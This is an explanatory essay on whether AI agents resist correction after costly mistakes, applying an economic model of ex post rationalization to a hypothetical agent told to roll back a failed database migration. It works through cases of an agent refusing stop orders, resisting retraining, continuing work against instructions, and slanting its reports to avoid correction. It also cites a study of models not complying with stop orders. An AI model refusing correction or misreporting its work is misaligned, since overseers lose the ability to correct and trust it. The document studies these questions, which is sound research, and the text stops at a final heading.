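# Whether AI systems resist correction after costly earlier choices

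## What correction is, and why earlier costs might matter to it

In AI safety research, corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to cooperate when the people responsible for it stop it, contradict it or change it. People themselves often resist correction after paying for something that turns out to be a mistake. They keep going and find reasons why the choice was right, a habit psychologists have studied for decades. Corrigibility researchers have mostly worried about a different obstacle, the agent's plans for the future. Both subjects bear on whether an AI system that justifies its own past choices would accept correction after a costly mistake.

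Suppose a company gives an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and spend money, a budget of $100,000 to move its customer records from an old database to a new system. The agent compares the vendors, picks one and starts. After spending $80,000 on licences, computing and contractors, and copying about two thirds of the records, it learns that the new system cannot merge duplicate customers across the company's branches, which was the main reason for moving. The $80,000 cannot be recovered. The head of operations tells the agent to stop and roll back, which means returning every record to the old database and shutting the new one down.

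### Stopping, admitting, retraining

Correcting the agent could mean several things that are easy to confuse. The head of operations wants it to stop the copying and undo it. She may also want it to accept that choosing this system was wrong. The company or the model's developer may want to retrain the model so that it handles such projects differently in future.

An agent could accept any one of these corrections and resist the others. It might roll back at once but write in its closing report that the migration was sound and management was too timid to finish it. It might agree that it picked the wrong system but keep copying records because most have already been moved. Or it might roll back and admit the mistake but still resist retraining, because retraining would affect every later task while the rollback affects only this one.

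Even "stop and roll back" is two instructions, because rolling back requires the agent to keep working. In *Corrigibility*, the paper that introduced the term to the field, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) ask what shutdown should mean for an agent halfway through constructing a building. Dropping control of its heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but if it has to take down everything it has put up, some part of it must keep running for hours or days. The records case raises the same problem on a smaller scale. If the agent halts partway through copying, the company's customer records are split across two databases, and somebody has to keep working to repair that.

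Some of the work will also be impossible to undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course mid-task, separates the agent's own context, which an operator can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, where only some actions are reversible. The agent can delete copied records but cannot unsend an e-mail that told every customer about the new portal. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, distinguishes reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished workflow and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any rollback mechanism. So an agent that says it cannot roll back may be right, and an overseer has to rule this out before treating the answer as resistance.

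Some designs let the agent decide whether to reverse course. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes an agent that has its own rollback tool and instructions to use it when, for example, it believes its approach rests on a wrong assumption. This is a useful skill, but it doesn't show that the agent would also reverse course when someone else judges that it should.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives three reasons why a developer might want to change an agent's goal through retraining. The developer may have specified the goal wrongly (the company asked for a finished migration when it wanted usable records), the agent may have drawn the wrong lesson from its training examples, or the developer's preferences may have changed. Hudson treats shutdown as a special case, in which the new goal is to shut down immediately. This is convenient for proofs about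 incentives, but it ignores a difference between shutdown and admitting error that matters once an agent cares how its past looks. A company can shut an agent down without anyone deciding who was at fault, whereas admitting an error means saying who was at fault.

### The conditions for corrigibility

Soares and colleagues count an AI system as corrigible if it goes along with whatever its makers consider a correction, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. They set four minimum conditions:

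1. The agent at least tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive the people in charge of it.
3. If a safety measure such as an off switch breaks, it tends to repair the fault or at least report it.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it as it changes over time, and it creates other agents only if those are corrigible too.

In the records case, the agent carries out the rollback, accurately reports how serious the duplicates problem is, and says so if its spending alarm has failed. Any helper program it has started to copy records overnight stops too.

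The same paper lists five demands for the narrower problem of an off button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button. It should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press. Any agents it builds should also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it should pursue its ordinary goal. Without that last demand the problem would be trivial, because an agent that never does anything would satisfy the other four.

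Under this definition, a correction is whatever the makers regard as one, and they can be wrong. Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves for a simple model of the off-switch problem that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent, since a policy can satisfy the shutdown conditions and do net harm, or violate them and do net good. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) describes the practical difficulty that a model ought to push back on an instruction that leads to a bad outcome, yet people can no longer correct a model that pushes back.

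The four conditions still allow the agent to argue. Suppose it has found a cheap add-on that merges duplicates after all. A corrigible agent can tell the head of operations so, give its honest reasons, and roll back if she repeats the order. It may object, but it may not obstruct her. However, Thorstad (2026) cautions in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that different responses to a shutdown request may be desirable in different circumstances, so not every refusal is a defect. For example, an agent that takes two more minutes to finish writing a batch, because stopping would corrupt it, disobeys the literal order but helps the company.

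Discussions of off switches usually give too little attention to the condition about deception. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) describe corrigibility as following the overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. The head of operations probably learns about the failed migration from the agent's reports. If those reports slant the facts in favour of the original choice, she may never give the order, and the agent will have avoided correction without disobeying her.

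### Sunk costs and mistakes in hindsight

A sunk cost is a cost already paid that no later choice can recover, such as the $80,000 here. Under standard economic theory, the agent should ignore it and compare only future costs and benefits. Suppose finishing would use the remaining $20,000 and give the company a system worth $10,000 more to it than the old one, for a net loss of $10,000. Rolling back would cost $5,000, so it is better by $5,000. That difference would be the same if the agent had already spent $8,000 or $800,000.

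The choice of vendor was also an ex post mistake, meaning that it turned out worse than an available alternative (leaving the records alone). This says very little about the quality of the decision. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (Eyster, Li and Ridout, 2021), an economic model of people who justify their past choices, uses "mistake" in this limited sense and points out that the action may have been optimal beforehand. Suppose that a fully working system would have been worth $150,000 to the company, and that on the evidence available at the start the chance of getting one was nine in ten. Success would have gained the company $50,000 after costs. Failure, caught when the agent caught it, cost $85,000 including the rollback. The expected gain was 0.9 × $50,000 − 0.1 × $85,000, or $36,500, so the choice was a good bet even though it lost money.

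So an agent that says "the decision was reasonable on what I knew" may be entirely right, and an overseer who hears that as stubbornness has misread it. The agent would be rationalizing if, after the discovery, it claimed that merging duplicates never mattered much and that the new interface was what the company really needed. It would then have changed its view of what is valuable to justify the old choice, and an agent that acts on the changed view will want to finish the migration.

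### Two sources of the same refusal

Suppose the agent tells the head of operations that most of the records are already in the new system and that rolling back now would do more harm than finishing. This reply could have two quite different causes.

An agent may resist correction for a forward-looking reason, because correction would prevent something it still wants. ("Wants" is shorthand here for what its behaviour pursues.) If its goal is to complete a migration, halting it would prevent that, and Soares and colleagues argue that agents with almost any goal have an incentive of this sort by default. The reason may also be backward-looking, because correction would show that the past choice was wrong. Once the records are back in the old database, the $80,000 has bought nothing and nobody can call the purchase a success. While the migration continues, someone can still argue that the purchase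 was worth the money. Eyster and colleagues model an agent that picks the most flattering account of its past choice from a set of plausible ones and lets that account partly guide what it does next.

The wording of a refusal won't settle whether the agent is weighing future costs or protecting its past choice, but researchers can test this by varying the case. They can keep the records copied, the $20,000 cost to finish and the $5,000 cost to roll back the same, while setting the amount already spent at $8,000 in one version and $80,000 in another. They can also vary who made the first choice, so that in some versions the company's IT director picked the vendor and the agent only carried out the plan. An agent that cares only about the future has no reason to answer differently across these versions. An agent that is protecting its past choice should resist more when more money has been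 spent and when it made the choice itself.

Eyster and colleagues illustrate the role of choice with an example adapted from the economist Richard Thaler. Bob pays $100 for a basketball ticket and drives to the game through a snowstorm, though he would have stayed at home if the ticket had been free. If he had instead got the ticket for free and lost $100 to an unusually high utility bill, it would be strange for him to drive through the snow because of that loss. He would have the same ticket and be out the same $100, but he would have no choice of his own to justify.

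Both variations are necessary. Sensitivity to the size of the loss could come simply from disliking being behind, and Eyster and colleagues note that a leading theory of this type, in which people measure losses against what they expected, predicts that Bob will behave the same way whether or not he chose to buy. An effect of responsibility points to justification, and responsibility does seem to matter in people. Eyster and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Martens and Orzen in which sunk-cost effects were substantially larger when subjects had made the initial investment decision themselves. They also cite a study of corporate acquisitions by Guenzel, who found that when events after the deal raised its cost, companies became less willing to sell what they had bought. This effect was much weaker if the chief executive who led the deal had stepped down.

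The test has to hold the remaining work fixed, because in real projects less work remains as more money is spent, and an agent that resists more after spending $80,000 may just be closer to the end. Reputation is harder to control for. An agent that expects its overseers to replace or retrain it if they judge it incompetent has a forward-looking reason to defend its expensive choices in particular, so it would show the same pattern as an agent that cares about past costs for their own sake. Telling the agent that nothing further depends on who was to blame would help separate the two, provided the agent believes it.

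### What "its own choice" means for a language model

Bob knows that he bought the ticket, but it is less clear what it means for an agent built on a language model to have made an earlier choice. A language model is a program that continues a given text, one word or fragment of a word at a time. Developers first train it to predict a very large amount of text, then train it towards the behaviour they want, typically with reinforcement learning, which strengthens responses that earn a high score. As Hudson describes, they also patch rarer faults found after release. To run the model as an agent, another program, often called a harness, gives it instructions and a list of tools. The model writes a reply, which may include a command. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends the full text back to the model for the next reply. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues,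 2026) represents the record of such a run as the initial instructions followed by a sequence of messages, some from the agent and some containing tool results.

When the order to roll back arrives, the model reads it at the end of a text that already contains its comparison of the vendors and its confident recommendation. Unless the harness keeps separate notes, that text is the model's only memory of the choice. "The agent's own choice" therefore means a choice that the text attributes to the agent, and an experimenter can reassign it by editing a few lines. The model may also keep arguing for the migration without any real motive, merely because texts in which an agent has argued for something tend to continue that way. This possibility has no clear parallel in Bob's case. The tendency would probably depend more on who wrote the earlier messages than on how many dollars were lost.

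Biyani and colleagues cut one of these recorded sessions at some point, insert an order to stop, and see what the model does next. Across seven models, 0.8% of responses did not comply on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% on sessions recorded from real developers' work. The models' stated reasons included that the task comes first and that the work was nearly finished. Both sound forward-looking, but an agent defending its past effort could equally say the work was nearly finished, and the researchers caution that a stated reason does not establish the underlying motivation. They measure how late the order came by its position in the record, not by the cost of the earlier work, and they do not tell the model in any of their six stop orders that its earlier work was a mistake. In the developer sessions, all seven models read the same recordings, so most of them saw another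 system's work where their own would normally be.

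## How an agent can come to prefer what it has already done

To predict how an agent that protects its past choices would respond to correction, we need an exact account of how it behaves. Eyster and colleagues built one for people. They start from the standard economic model, in which a person picks whatever best serves fixed preferences, and add a single term for the wish to have been right, which produces most of their results.

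### Two choices with news in between

The agent first picks an action, a₁, from a menu. It then learns the state of the world, s, such as the weather or the true cost of a project. Finally it picks a second action, a₂, from a menu that can depend on its first action and on the news. (Only someone who has bought a ticket can choose to use it.)

A utility function gives a score to every combination of a₁, a₂ and s. The agent's material utility, u, scores what it values apart from any wish to justify itself. The agent also has a set of rationales, which are utility functions it could plausibly adopt as its own. Material utility always belongs to this set, so nothing forces the agent to deceive itself. At the second step it chooses an action a₂ and a rationale v together, to make this sum as large as possible:

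$$(1-\gamma)\,u(a_1,a_2,s)\;+\;\gamma\Big[\,v(a_1,a_2,s)-\max_{\hat a_1,\,\hat a_2} v(\hat a_1,\hat a_2,s)\Big]$$

The first part is material utility, with weight 1 − γ. The part in brackets, which Eyster and colleagues call rationalization utility, has weight γ. It is the score of what the agent did minus the score of the best course it could have followed from the start had it known s, with both scored under the rationale the agent has adopted. That best course can start with any action on the original menu, including those the agent turned down. The bracket is therefore zero when the agent's course was the best possible and negative otherwise, so it measures regret by a standard the agent picks. An agent with γ = 0 is the ordinary one from economics textbooks, while an agent with γ = 1 cares only about having been right by that standard.

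If the first action turned out to be the best one by material utility, the agent can keep u as its rationale, do whatever is materially best next and have no regret. So its behaviour differs from the textbook agent's only after an ex post mistake. After a mistake, it may be able to reduce its regret by adopting some other rationale v. Its second action then maximizes (1 − γ)u + γv, so the rationale it adopted to excuse the first action also influences the second.

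When making the first choice, the agent has no past to justify, so it chooses by expected material utility. A naive agent expects to behave sensibly afterwards, while a sophisticated one foresees its own rationalizing and takes it into account. If the first action also affects how much the agent will learn, a sophisticated agent has a reason to avoid finding out whether it was wrong. Without news, the choice that looked best at the start still looks best, so the agent never has to give up material utility to defend it.

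### The snowstorm in numbers

In the worked example, Bob has a $100 ticket to a game, but there is a snowstorm. Seeing the game is worth $180 to him, and driving through the storm is as bad as losing $200. Once he has the ticket, going would leave him the equivalent of $20 worse off, so a textbook rational agent in his place would stay home. The available rationales all use the same values for the storm and for money, and differ only in θ, the value of the game, which can be anything from $0 to $400.

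If he stays at home, he has lost $100, so his material utility is −100. Under a rationale θ, the best course in hindsight was either not to buy the ticket, which scores 0, or to buy it and go, which scores θ − 200 − 100. If θ is 300 or less, not buying was best and he regrets the full $100. Claiming a θ above 300 increases his regret, because he has then missed a game he says he would have loved. His rationalization utility is therefore −100 at best. Both parts of the sum are −100, so the total is also −100, whatever γ is.

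If he goes, his material utility is 180 − 200 − 100, or −120. But he can now tell himself that the game is worth $300 or more. At that value, buying the ticket and driving through the storm is at least as good as never having bought the ticket, so he no longer feels regret.

| Bob's second choice | Material utility | Best available rationalization utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | −100 | −100 | −100 |
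| Go to the game | −120 | 0 | −120(1 − γ) |

Bob goes if −120(1 − γ) is greater than −100, which is true when γ is above 1/6. A fairly small wish to have been right is therefore enough to make him go.

Repeating the calculation with other ticket prices shows the sunk-cost effect. Going leaves Bob $20 worse off whatever the ticket price p, but for prices up to $200 he goes when γ is above 20/(20 + p). That threshold is 1/2 for a $20 ticket and 1/10 for a $180 ticket. With a free ticket, he stays at home.

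The range of rationales matters as much as γ. If Bob could not convince himself that any game is worth more than $250, he could justify only part of the purchase, and he would go only if γ were above 2/7. If the most he could believe a game was worth were $200, no value of γ would make going the better choice. So an agent that cares a great deal about having been right can still behave sensibly if it cannot find a believable justification for its earlier choice.

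### Two cases in which Bob stays at home

The formula also accounts for the Bob who got his ticket for free and lost the $100 to a utility bill. He had only one option at the first step, so the best course he could have followed also includes the ticket and the bill. Under his true preferences, that course ends with him staying at home, and going would lose him $20 for no benefit.

Eyster and colleagues get the same result with a financial option, even though Bob chose to buy it. He pays $100 for a contract that he can use only on the day of the game. Using it brings in $180 in good weather and loses another $20 in a snowstorm, which are the payoffs of the basketball story converted into money. There is a snowstorm, so letting the contract expire leaves him $100 down and using it leaves him $120 down. No believable rationale justifies the larger loss, so he lets the contract expire, however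 high his γ is.

This case counts against a simpler explanation, that Bob makes a reasoning error by treating an unused ticket as a waste of $100. An unused contract also wastes $100, yet paying another $20 to avoid that would be bizarre. But the example relies on the reader's sense of what is bizarre, not on an experiment.

Rationalization therefore needs some vagueness about what the outcome is worth. The value of political aims is often very vague, even when the losses are terrible. Eyster and colleagues cite a senior leader of the Irish Republican Army who conceded in 1978 that years of violence had achieved almost nothing. He concluded that the movement could not give up, because that would mean admitting its members had died for nothing.

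### Too much leads to more, too little to less

The paper's main theorem, Theorem 5.2, shows that the distortion runs in the same direction as in the ticket example, even with different numbers, as long as the first action, the second action and the rationale are complements. This means that each can be ranked from low to high, and that raising one never reduces the gain from raising another. In Bob's case, holding a ticket makes it more worthwhile to set out for the game, and loving basketball makes both buying the ticket and going more worthwhile. The theorem also requires that a higher first action does not rule out higher second actions.

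Under these conditions, if the first action was too high in hindsight, the second action will be at least as high as the materially best one, and the agent can be described as acting on a rationale at least as high as its true preferences. If the first action was too low, the second action will be no higher than the materially best one, and the rationale no higher than the true preferences. The theorem allows the distortion to be zero, as it is for Bob when γ is 1/10 and he has a $100 ticket. It rules out a distortion in the opposite direction, in which Bob would overreact to his mistake and abandon something he ought to finish.

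A firm developing a new product has the same problem as Bob. It invests in a first stage, learns how expensive that stage was, and then decides how much to invest in a second. The chance of success rises with both investments, and each makes the other more productive. A textbook firm ignores a cost overrun in the first stage because the money is already spent. A rationalizing firm that learns it spent too much raises its estimate of the profits and spends more on the second stage than it should. Researchers could check this in companies listed on the stock market, which publish forecasts to justify their decisions to shareholders. If these companies rationalize, a surprise increase in past costs should lead to higher forecasts of future profit.

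The other half of the theorem is that a rationalizer that wrongly held back will tend to keep holding back. This is easy to overlook because people usually associate sunk costs with persistence. Suppose the firm was cautious and the first stage turned out to be a bargain. Investing heavily now would mean admitting that the caution was a mistake, so the firm lowers its opinion of the product and continues to invest too little.

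Theorem 5.3 concerns the options that the agent turned down. These still matter to a rationalizer after the first choice, though not to a textbook agent, because a rationalizer's regret depends on the best thing it could have done. Suppose a gym sells a basic, a standard and a premium membership, each with a higher fee and a lower price per visit than the one before. A member on the standard plan would like to believe that he loves exercise, but if he did, he should have bought premium. When the gym withdraws the premium plan, he can claim more enthusiasm without implying that he chose the wrong plan, and he visits at least as often as before, although his own plan has not changed. Eyster and colleagues suggest that a firm with customers like this may gain by dropping expensive plans that hardly anyone buys. Researchers can test the theorem without knowing which choice is materially best,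 by changing the rejected options and checking whether the later choice changes.

### The same decision twice

Rationalization can also affect decisions that have no practical connection with each other. Suppose an agent makes a choice, learns what the best choice was, and then faces the identical problem again. Its first choice does not affect what is best the second time. But choosing well now would make its first choice look bad, so its second choice moves only part of the way towards the best one. Eyster and colleagues call this behaviour sticky.

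Suppose, for example, that a participant in an experiment estimates some quantity at 70. She then sees evidence that, given her honest prior beliefs, makes 40 the right estimate, and she is asked again. The penalty for each answer is the square of its distance from the right one. If her γ is 1/2 and her rationales allow it, she does best by believing that the right estimate is now 60 and answering 50. On that belief both of her answers were 10 out, which is much easier to accept than a single answer that was 30 out. Another participant who saw the evidence first and answered only once would have no earlier answer to defend and would say 40, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the earlier answer. Eyster and colleagues cite an experiment by Falk and Zimmermann in which people's later estimates leaned towards their earlier ones.

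The model covers both the participant, who adapts her beliefs, and Bob, who adapts his tastes. In the belief version, the agent has a set of prior beliefs it could plausibly have started from, including the prior it really had. After the evidence arrives, it picks a prior that makes its first action look good and correctly updates that prior using Bayes' rule. It accepts the evidence but revises its view of what was likely beforehand. Each prior produces its own utility function, so the mathematics is the same as in the taste version.

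Outsiders may find it easier to deal with an agent that justifies its past choices by changing its beliefs than with one that changes its preferences. Overwhelming evidence leads people with different priors to similar conclusions, which leaves a rationalizer of beliefs with little room. Preferences are harder to challenge with evidence, since no amount of evidence about snowstorms will show that Bob doesn't love basketball.

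### What the model needs to assume

The theory makes no new prediction if the agent can adopt a rationale under which no action is regrettable. Suppose Bob can take the stoic view that no outcome is better than any other. He can then set his rationalization utility to zero whatever he does, so he has no need to defend his past choices and can simply choose what is materially best.

The theory's predictions therefore depend on which rationales count as plausible. If a modeller can add any rationale, the theory can explain almost any behaviour. Eyster and colleagues recommend including only preferences that some people in the relevant population would act on with full information. Some fans would pay $100 for a game knowing that they would have to drive through snow to see it, so Bob can persuade himself that he is one of them. Virtually nobody would pay $100 to eat a basketball ticket, so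 he can't justify his purchase that way. This rule is reasonable for people, about whom a lot is commonly known, but it is much harder to apply to an agent whose range of believable preferences nobody has established.

Eyster and colleagues also intend the theory only for uncertainty that seems predictable in hindsight, although its formula does not distinguish this kind from any other. A gambler who loses at roulette can easily remember that the bet was a matter of chance, while someone who hired the wrong person or backed the wrong project is more likely to feel that they should have known. The researchers advise experimenters to use tasks that require judgement and to avoid dice and coin flips. An experiment in which a gamble goes wrong by chance may find no effect even in an agent that readily rationalizes its judgements.

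The model also leaves out some known psychology, such as Imas's experimental finding that people take more risk after a loss that exists only on paper and less after one they have realized. The extended version, which covers more than two steps, allows the agent to change its rationale from one step to the next. But at each step the agent also has to justify what it did earlier, which tends to keep its rationales consistent.

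### Inferring the rationales from behaviour

Psychologists usually study rationalization by asking people about their attitudes. That may not work if people's reasons are too complicated to put into words, or if they tell a researcher one story and themselves another. Eyster and colleagues prove that an observer can in principle infer rationalization from choices alone. With enough data on the agent's second choices, only one value of γ, one material utility function and one set of rationales fit, apart from changes of scale and rationales the agent would never use.

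For example, a customer with a γ of 0.2 orders a desk that is worth $100 to her, though she could persuade herself it is worth as much as $200. After ordering, she learns two prices: a starting fee that she must pay in any case, and a finishing price that she can pay or refuse. A textbook customer would pay up to $100 to finish, whatever the fee was. This customer will pay up to $100 plus a quarter of the fee, because the fee counts with a weight of γ/(1 − γ). After a $40 fee, she will pay up to $110. After an $80 fee, she will pay up to $120, and a larger fee does not raise that amount because she has reached the $200 limit on what she can persuade herself the desk is worth.

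If an observer plots her highest acceptable finishing price against the fee, the starting point of the line gives her material value, its slope gives γ, and the height at which it flattens gives her most extreme rationale. A researcher who compared only fees of $80 and $800, both on the flat part, would see no difference and might wrongly conclude that sunk costs do not affect her.

The general theorem also requires the observer to see how the agent behaves after first choices it would not normally make. To make this possible, Eyster and colleagues suppose that the agent occasionally chooses by mistake, or that the menus depend on an irrelevant horse race. This requirement is easier to meet with a language model, since an experimenter can write a first choice into its record.

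The theorem also assumes that the agent fits the model. A companion theorem lists conditions that an agent's choices meet exactly when some version of the model describes them, so observations can show that the model is wrong. But choices alone don't show who the justification is for. The same equations describe an employee who can influence the standard by which a boss judges past performance, and that employee makes the same choices as someone who is privately convinced by the justification.

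### Changing one's mind without a mistake

In 1982, the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens modelled convenient beliefs, using the example of workers in hazardous industries who come to believe that their jobs are safe. A blog post at Econlib describes the agents in their model as fully rational and deliberately choosing to be irrational.

Yang (2025), in *An Axiomatic Model of Cognitive Dissonance*, develops this idea into a general theory that competes with the one above. In his main example, a worker thinks a chemical at a plant is equally likely to be safe or poisonous. A period of work there is worth 2 to him if the chemical is safe and −4 if it is poisonous, for an average of −1. He takes the job because there is a recession and being out of work would be worth −4. In the next period the economy recovers and leaving is worth 0, so at the start he would want his later self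 to leave. But working next to the chemical is frightening, and he calms himself by coming to believe that it is probably safe. Once he puts the chance of poison below one in three, he stays because staying looks better than leaving.

The worker has made no mistake, because taking the job was at least as good as the alternative whether or not the chemical is poisonous. In the model of Eyster and colleagues, he therefore has nothing to regret and would leave. He has also learned nothing new, but in Yang's account, the possibility that a past action might have bad consequences is enough to make him stay.

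The two theories also limit self-deception differently. Eyster and colleagues let the agent adopt any rationale in its set without penalty, but none outside it. Yang's agent can move its beliefs as far as it likes, but each step away from its original belief carries a larger penalty. It weighs this penalty against how good the new belief makes the past decision look, and a parameter called the dissonance factor sets how much looking good counts.

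The two theories differ partly in when the distortion begins, which matters to someone who wants to correct the agent. If Eyster and colleagues are right, it begins when the agent learns of its mistake, and the agent's judgement is sound until then. If Yang is right, the agent may start to play down the risks as soon as it acts, so it could already have decided there is little to worry about by the time a warning arrives. Both theories predict stronger distortion after a free choice than after an assigned one. Yang's reason is that a bad free choice reflects on the agent's competence.

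Yariv's *I'll See It When I Believe It* assumes that people have a taste for consistency. People in her model adjust their beliefs to make their past actions look more desirable and read new evidence as confirming what they already think. As a result, they can become overconfident or underconfident, stick to their actions too long and even prefer less accurate information. Eyster and colleagues point out that rejected options don't affect later choices in her model. Changing those options while keeping the chosen one fixed could therefore help distinguish the two theories.

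### Cushman's defence of rationalization

These models treat rationalization as something that leads people away from good decisions. In *Rationalization is rational*, the psychologist Cushman (2020) argues that it is often a way of learning. He wants to know why people come to believe the stories they invent about their own actions. In one experiment he describes, researchers tricked participants into thinking they had unconsciously chosen between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. Those who thought they had chosen Greece began to like it more, even though they had made no real choice from which they could have learned about their tastes. It seems odd that evolution would have produced minds that work this way.

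Cushman argues that much of what people do comes from instinct, custom or habit, which often contain useful information that the person has never put into words. An infant pulls back from a ledge by instinct, without any belief about heights. If the infant then concludes that heights are dangerous, it has made up a reason for what it did, but the reason is true and will help it later. In Fiji, custom forbids pregnant women to eat certain seafood, most of which is toxic. A woman may follow the rule simply because others do. If she explains her behaviour by supposing that the seafood is harmful, she can work out that she should not give it to a sick relative either. Cushman calls this kind of made-up reason a useful fiction.

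Cushman has to explain why people would settle on true accounts of their actions rather than absurd ones. For example, someone who recoils from a snake could conclude that snakes shoot crossbows. He suggests that people use what they already know to reason backwards from an action to the beliefs and desires most likely to have produced it, much as they do when working out what another person is thinking. They do this only roughly, and he claims only that it helps on average.

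Cushman also describes a case where rationalization would not help. Suppose you want a cookie, believe the cookies are in the kitchen, and walk into the living room by mistake. You could make sense of this by deciding that you never wanted a cookie, or that the cookies must be in the living room, but either conclusion would add a second error to the first. If people only ever acted on good reasons or by mistake, he writes, rationalization would do nothing but spread the mistakes.

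So his defence works only when an action carries information that the person's reasoning lacks. It does not help Bob. His purchase is some evidence that he valued a game in good weather at $100 or more, but no evidence for the $300 valuation he needs to justify the drive. He now knows everything he knew when he bought the ticket, and he also knows about the storm. The defence also fails whenever later news shows that a choice was a mistake, unless the agent has forgotten its original reasons and the choice is the only remaining evidence of them.

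The journal published more than two dozen commentaries along with the article. Veit, Dewhurst and colleagues (2020), in *The rationale of rationalization*, broadly accept the idea of a useful fiction but find it unclear whether the beliefs and desires are supposed to be real or part of the fiction. Another commentary objects that rationalization is adaptive only in some domains and probably harmful in many important ones. A third suggests that its main benefit is social, because people who act in line with their stated reasons are more predictable and therefore more attractive partners.

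Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, questions the evidence that people rationalise their choices. One classic experimental design does have a known flaw. People rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate them again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise, but this could happen even if nobody changed their mind, because the choice may reveal a preference that the first rating was too coarse to pick up. Eyster and colleagues acknowledge this problem and rely on a later experiment by Arad, who removed the flaw and still found that choosing an item made people value it more and made them more likely to choose it again.

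## Accepting or refusing a correction after a mistake: what the model predicts

Eyster and colleagues wrote their theory for people and firms. Their paper does not discuss AI systems or stop orders, so applying their formula to the records case is an extrapolation. The arithmetic shows how an agent that fits the theory would behave, but it does not establish that any AI system fits it.

### The threshold for refusing a stop order

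Suppose the records case is changed slightly to use the figures from the snowstorm example, in thousands of dollars. The agent has already spent c, which it can't recover. Finishing would cost another 200 and produce a system worth 180 to the company, so continuing would lose a further 20. Rolling back costs nothing. The agent can persuade itself that the finished system is worth anything from 0 to 400, and it must now either accept the order to stop or continue.

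Stopping works like Bob's staying at home: the total is −c, whatever γ is.

If it continues, its material utility is −(20 + c). As long as c is no more than 200, the agent can claim that the system is worth the full 200 + c it will have cost, and so have no regret. It refuses the order when the total from continuing is greater than −c:

$$-(1-\gamma)(20+c) > -c \;\iff\; \gamma(20+c) > 20 \;\iff\; \gamma > \frac{20}{c+20}$$

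When c is above 200, even a claim of 400 cannot cover the full cost. An agent that continues is left with a regret of c − 200, and its total becomes:

$$-(1-\gamma)(20+c)-\gamma(c-200) = -c-20+220\gamma$$

This is greater than −c when γ is above 20/220, or 1/11, however large c is.

| Already spent (c) | The agent refuses if γ is above |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1/2 |
| 100 | 1/6 |
| 180 | 1/10 |
| 200 | 1/11 |
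| 800 | 1/11 |

The 220 is the gap between the highest value the agent can claim for the system (400) and its real value (180). An agent with γ below 1/11 would accept this order even after losing ten million dollars, because it cannot exaggerate the system's value enough to make refusing worthwhile.

The threshold also depends on how much worse continuing is than stopping. While the agent can still cover its costs with a claim, it will accept a further loss of up to γ/(1 − γ) times what it has already lost. This limit equals the earlier loss if γ is 1/2, and a fifth of it if γ is 1/6. The agent is therefore most likely to refuse correction when stopping is only slightly better than continuing. In the original version of the case, with $80,000 spent, rolling back is better by only $5,000. The same steps give a threshold of 1/18, provided the agent can believe that the new system is worth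 $100,000 more than the old one, rather than $10,000 more.

These figures assume that the agent places no value on obeying the order itself, although a developer would normally train it to do so. Suppose instead that disobedience lowers utility by 100, both materially and under every rationale. With c at 100, the agent then refuses only if γ is above 6/11, up from 1/6. Most of this protection remains even if the agent can persuade itself that this particular order doesn't count, because disobedience still lowers its material utility. With c at 100, the threshold stays at 6/11, since a claim of 400 already covers the whole cost. With c at 200, it falls from 6/11 to 3/8, still well above the threshold of 1/11 without the penalty for disobedience.

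An agent may also welcome an off switch before a project starts and resist it afterwards. Suppose γ is 1/4 and c is 100. A sophisticated agent, which foresees its own rationalizing, knows that after bad news it would continue and end up with a material utility of −120, while a switch it could not block would leave it at −100. Judging by material utility, it wants the switch. Eyster and colleagues also describe an "empathetic sophisticate", which counts its future regret when it makes the first choice. This agent values continuing at −90 in total and a forced stop at −100, so it would rather keep the ability to refuse.

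### Retraining and contradiction

Suppose the developer wants to retrain the agent so that it rolls back the migration, and the agent can accept or block the retraining. If accepting leads to the rollback and blocking leads to a finished migration, the outcomes are the same as before, so the threshold is too. In the theory, the agent scores outcomes by its current preferences and places no value on avoiding retraining for its own sake.

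Retraining might instead leave this migration alone and affect only later, separate projects. Suppose the agent tested the vendor's software for 10 hours, and it turns out that 40 would have been right, both then and for the next project. The penalty for each choice is the square of its distance from 40. With a γ of 1/2, an agent that sets its own testing time will choose 30 hours next time. In general, if it can find suitable rationales, it leaves a fraction γ/(2 − γ) of the gap uncorrected. There is no threshold here, so any γ above zero preserves some of the old habit. A γ of 1/10 preserves about an hour and a half of the 30-hour gap.

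If the developer offers only the full 40 hours or the old 10 for the next project, the agent refuses the change only when γ is above 4/5. If it accepts, the lowest regret it can reach is 225, by claiming that 25 hours was right. If it refuses, it has no regret but loses 900 in material utility. On these assumptions, a rationalizer would accept a fixed rule for the future much more readily than an order to abandon an expensive project. If the developer left it room to interpret the rule, it would weaken the correction.

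Whether the agent accepts that it was wrong depends on its beliefs. Suppose that before the migration it honestly put the chance that the vendor could fix the duplicates fault at 50%, and that a repair is nine times as likely to fail if the fault is permanent as if it is fixable. After one failed repair, an honest agent lowers the chance of a fix to 10%. An agent that has persuaded itself that the chance was 80% all along lowers it only to 31%, even though it uses the new evidence correctly. After a second, independent failure, the honest agent puts the chance at about 1% and the other agent at about 5%.

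Repeated evidence can therefore change this agent's mind, but the overseer's word alone may not, because the agent can also revise its view of how reliable she is. If it decides that she would object to any migration, good or bad, it learns nothing from her objection, but a log showing that some customers still appear twice is harder to dismiss.

The theory also predicts that once the agent has stopped, it gains nothing by defending the migration. With c at 100, its regret is 100 under any claimed value up to 300, including the true value of 180, and higher claims increase it. Overstating the migration's value therefore helps only an agent that continues. An agent that rolls back and still reports that the migration was sound must have some other reason, such as protecting its reputation.

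### Four conditions for acceptance

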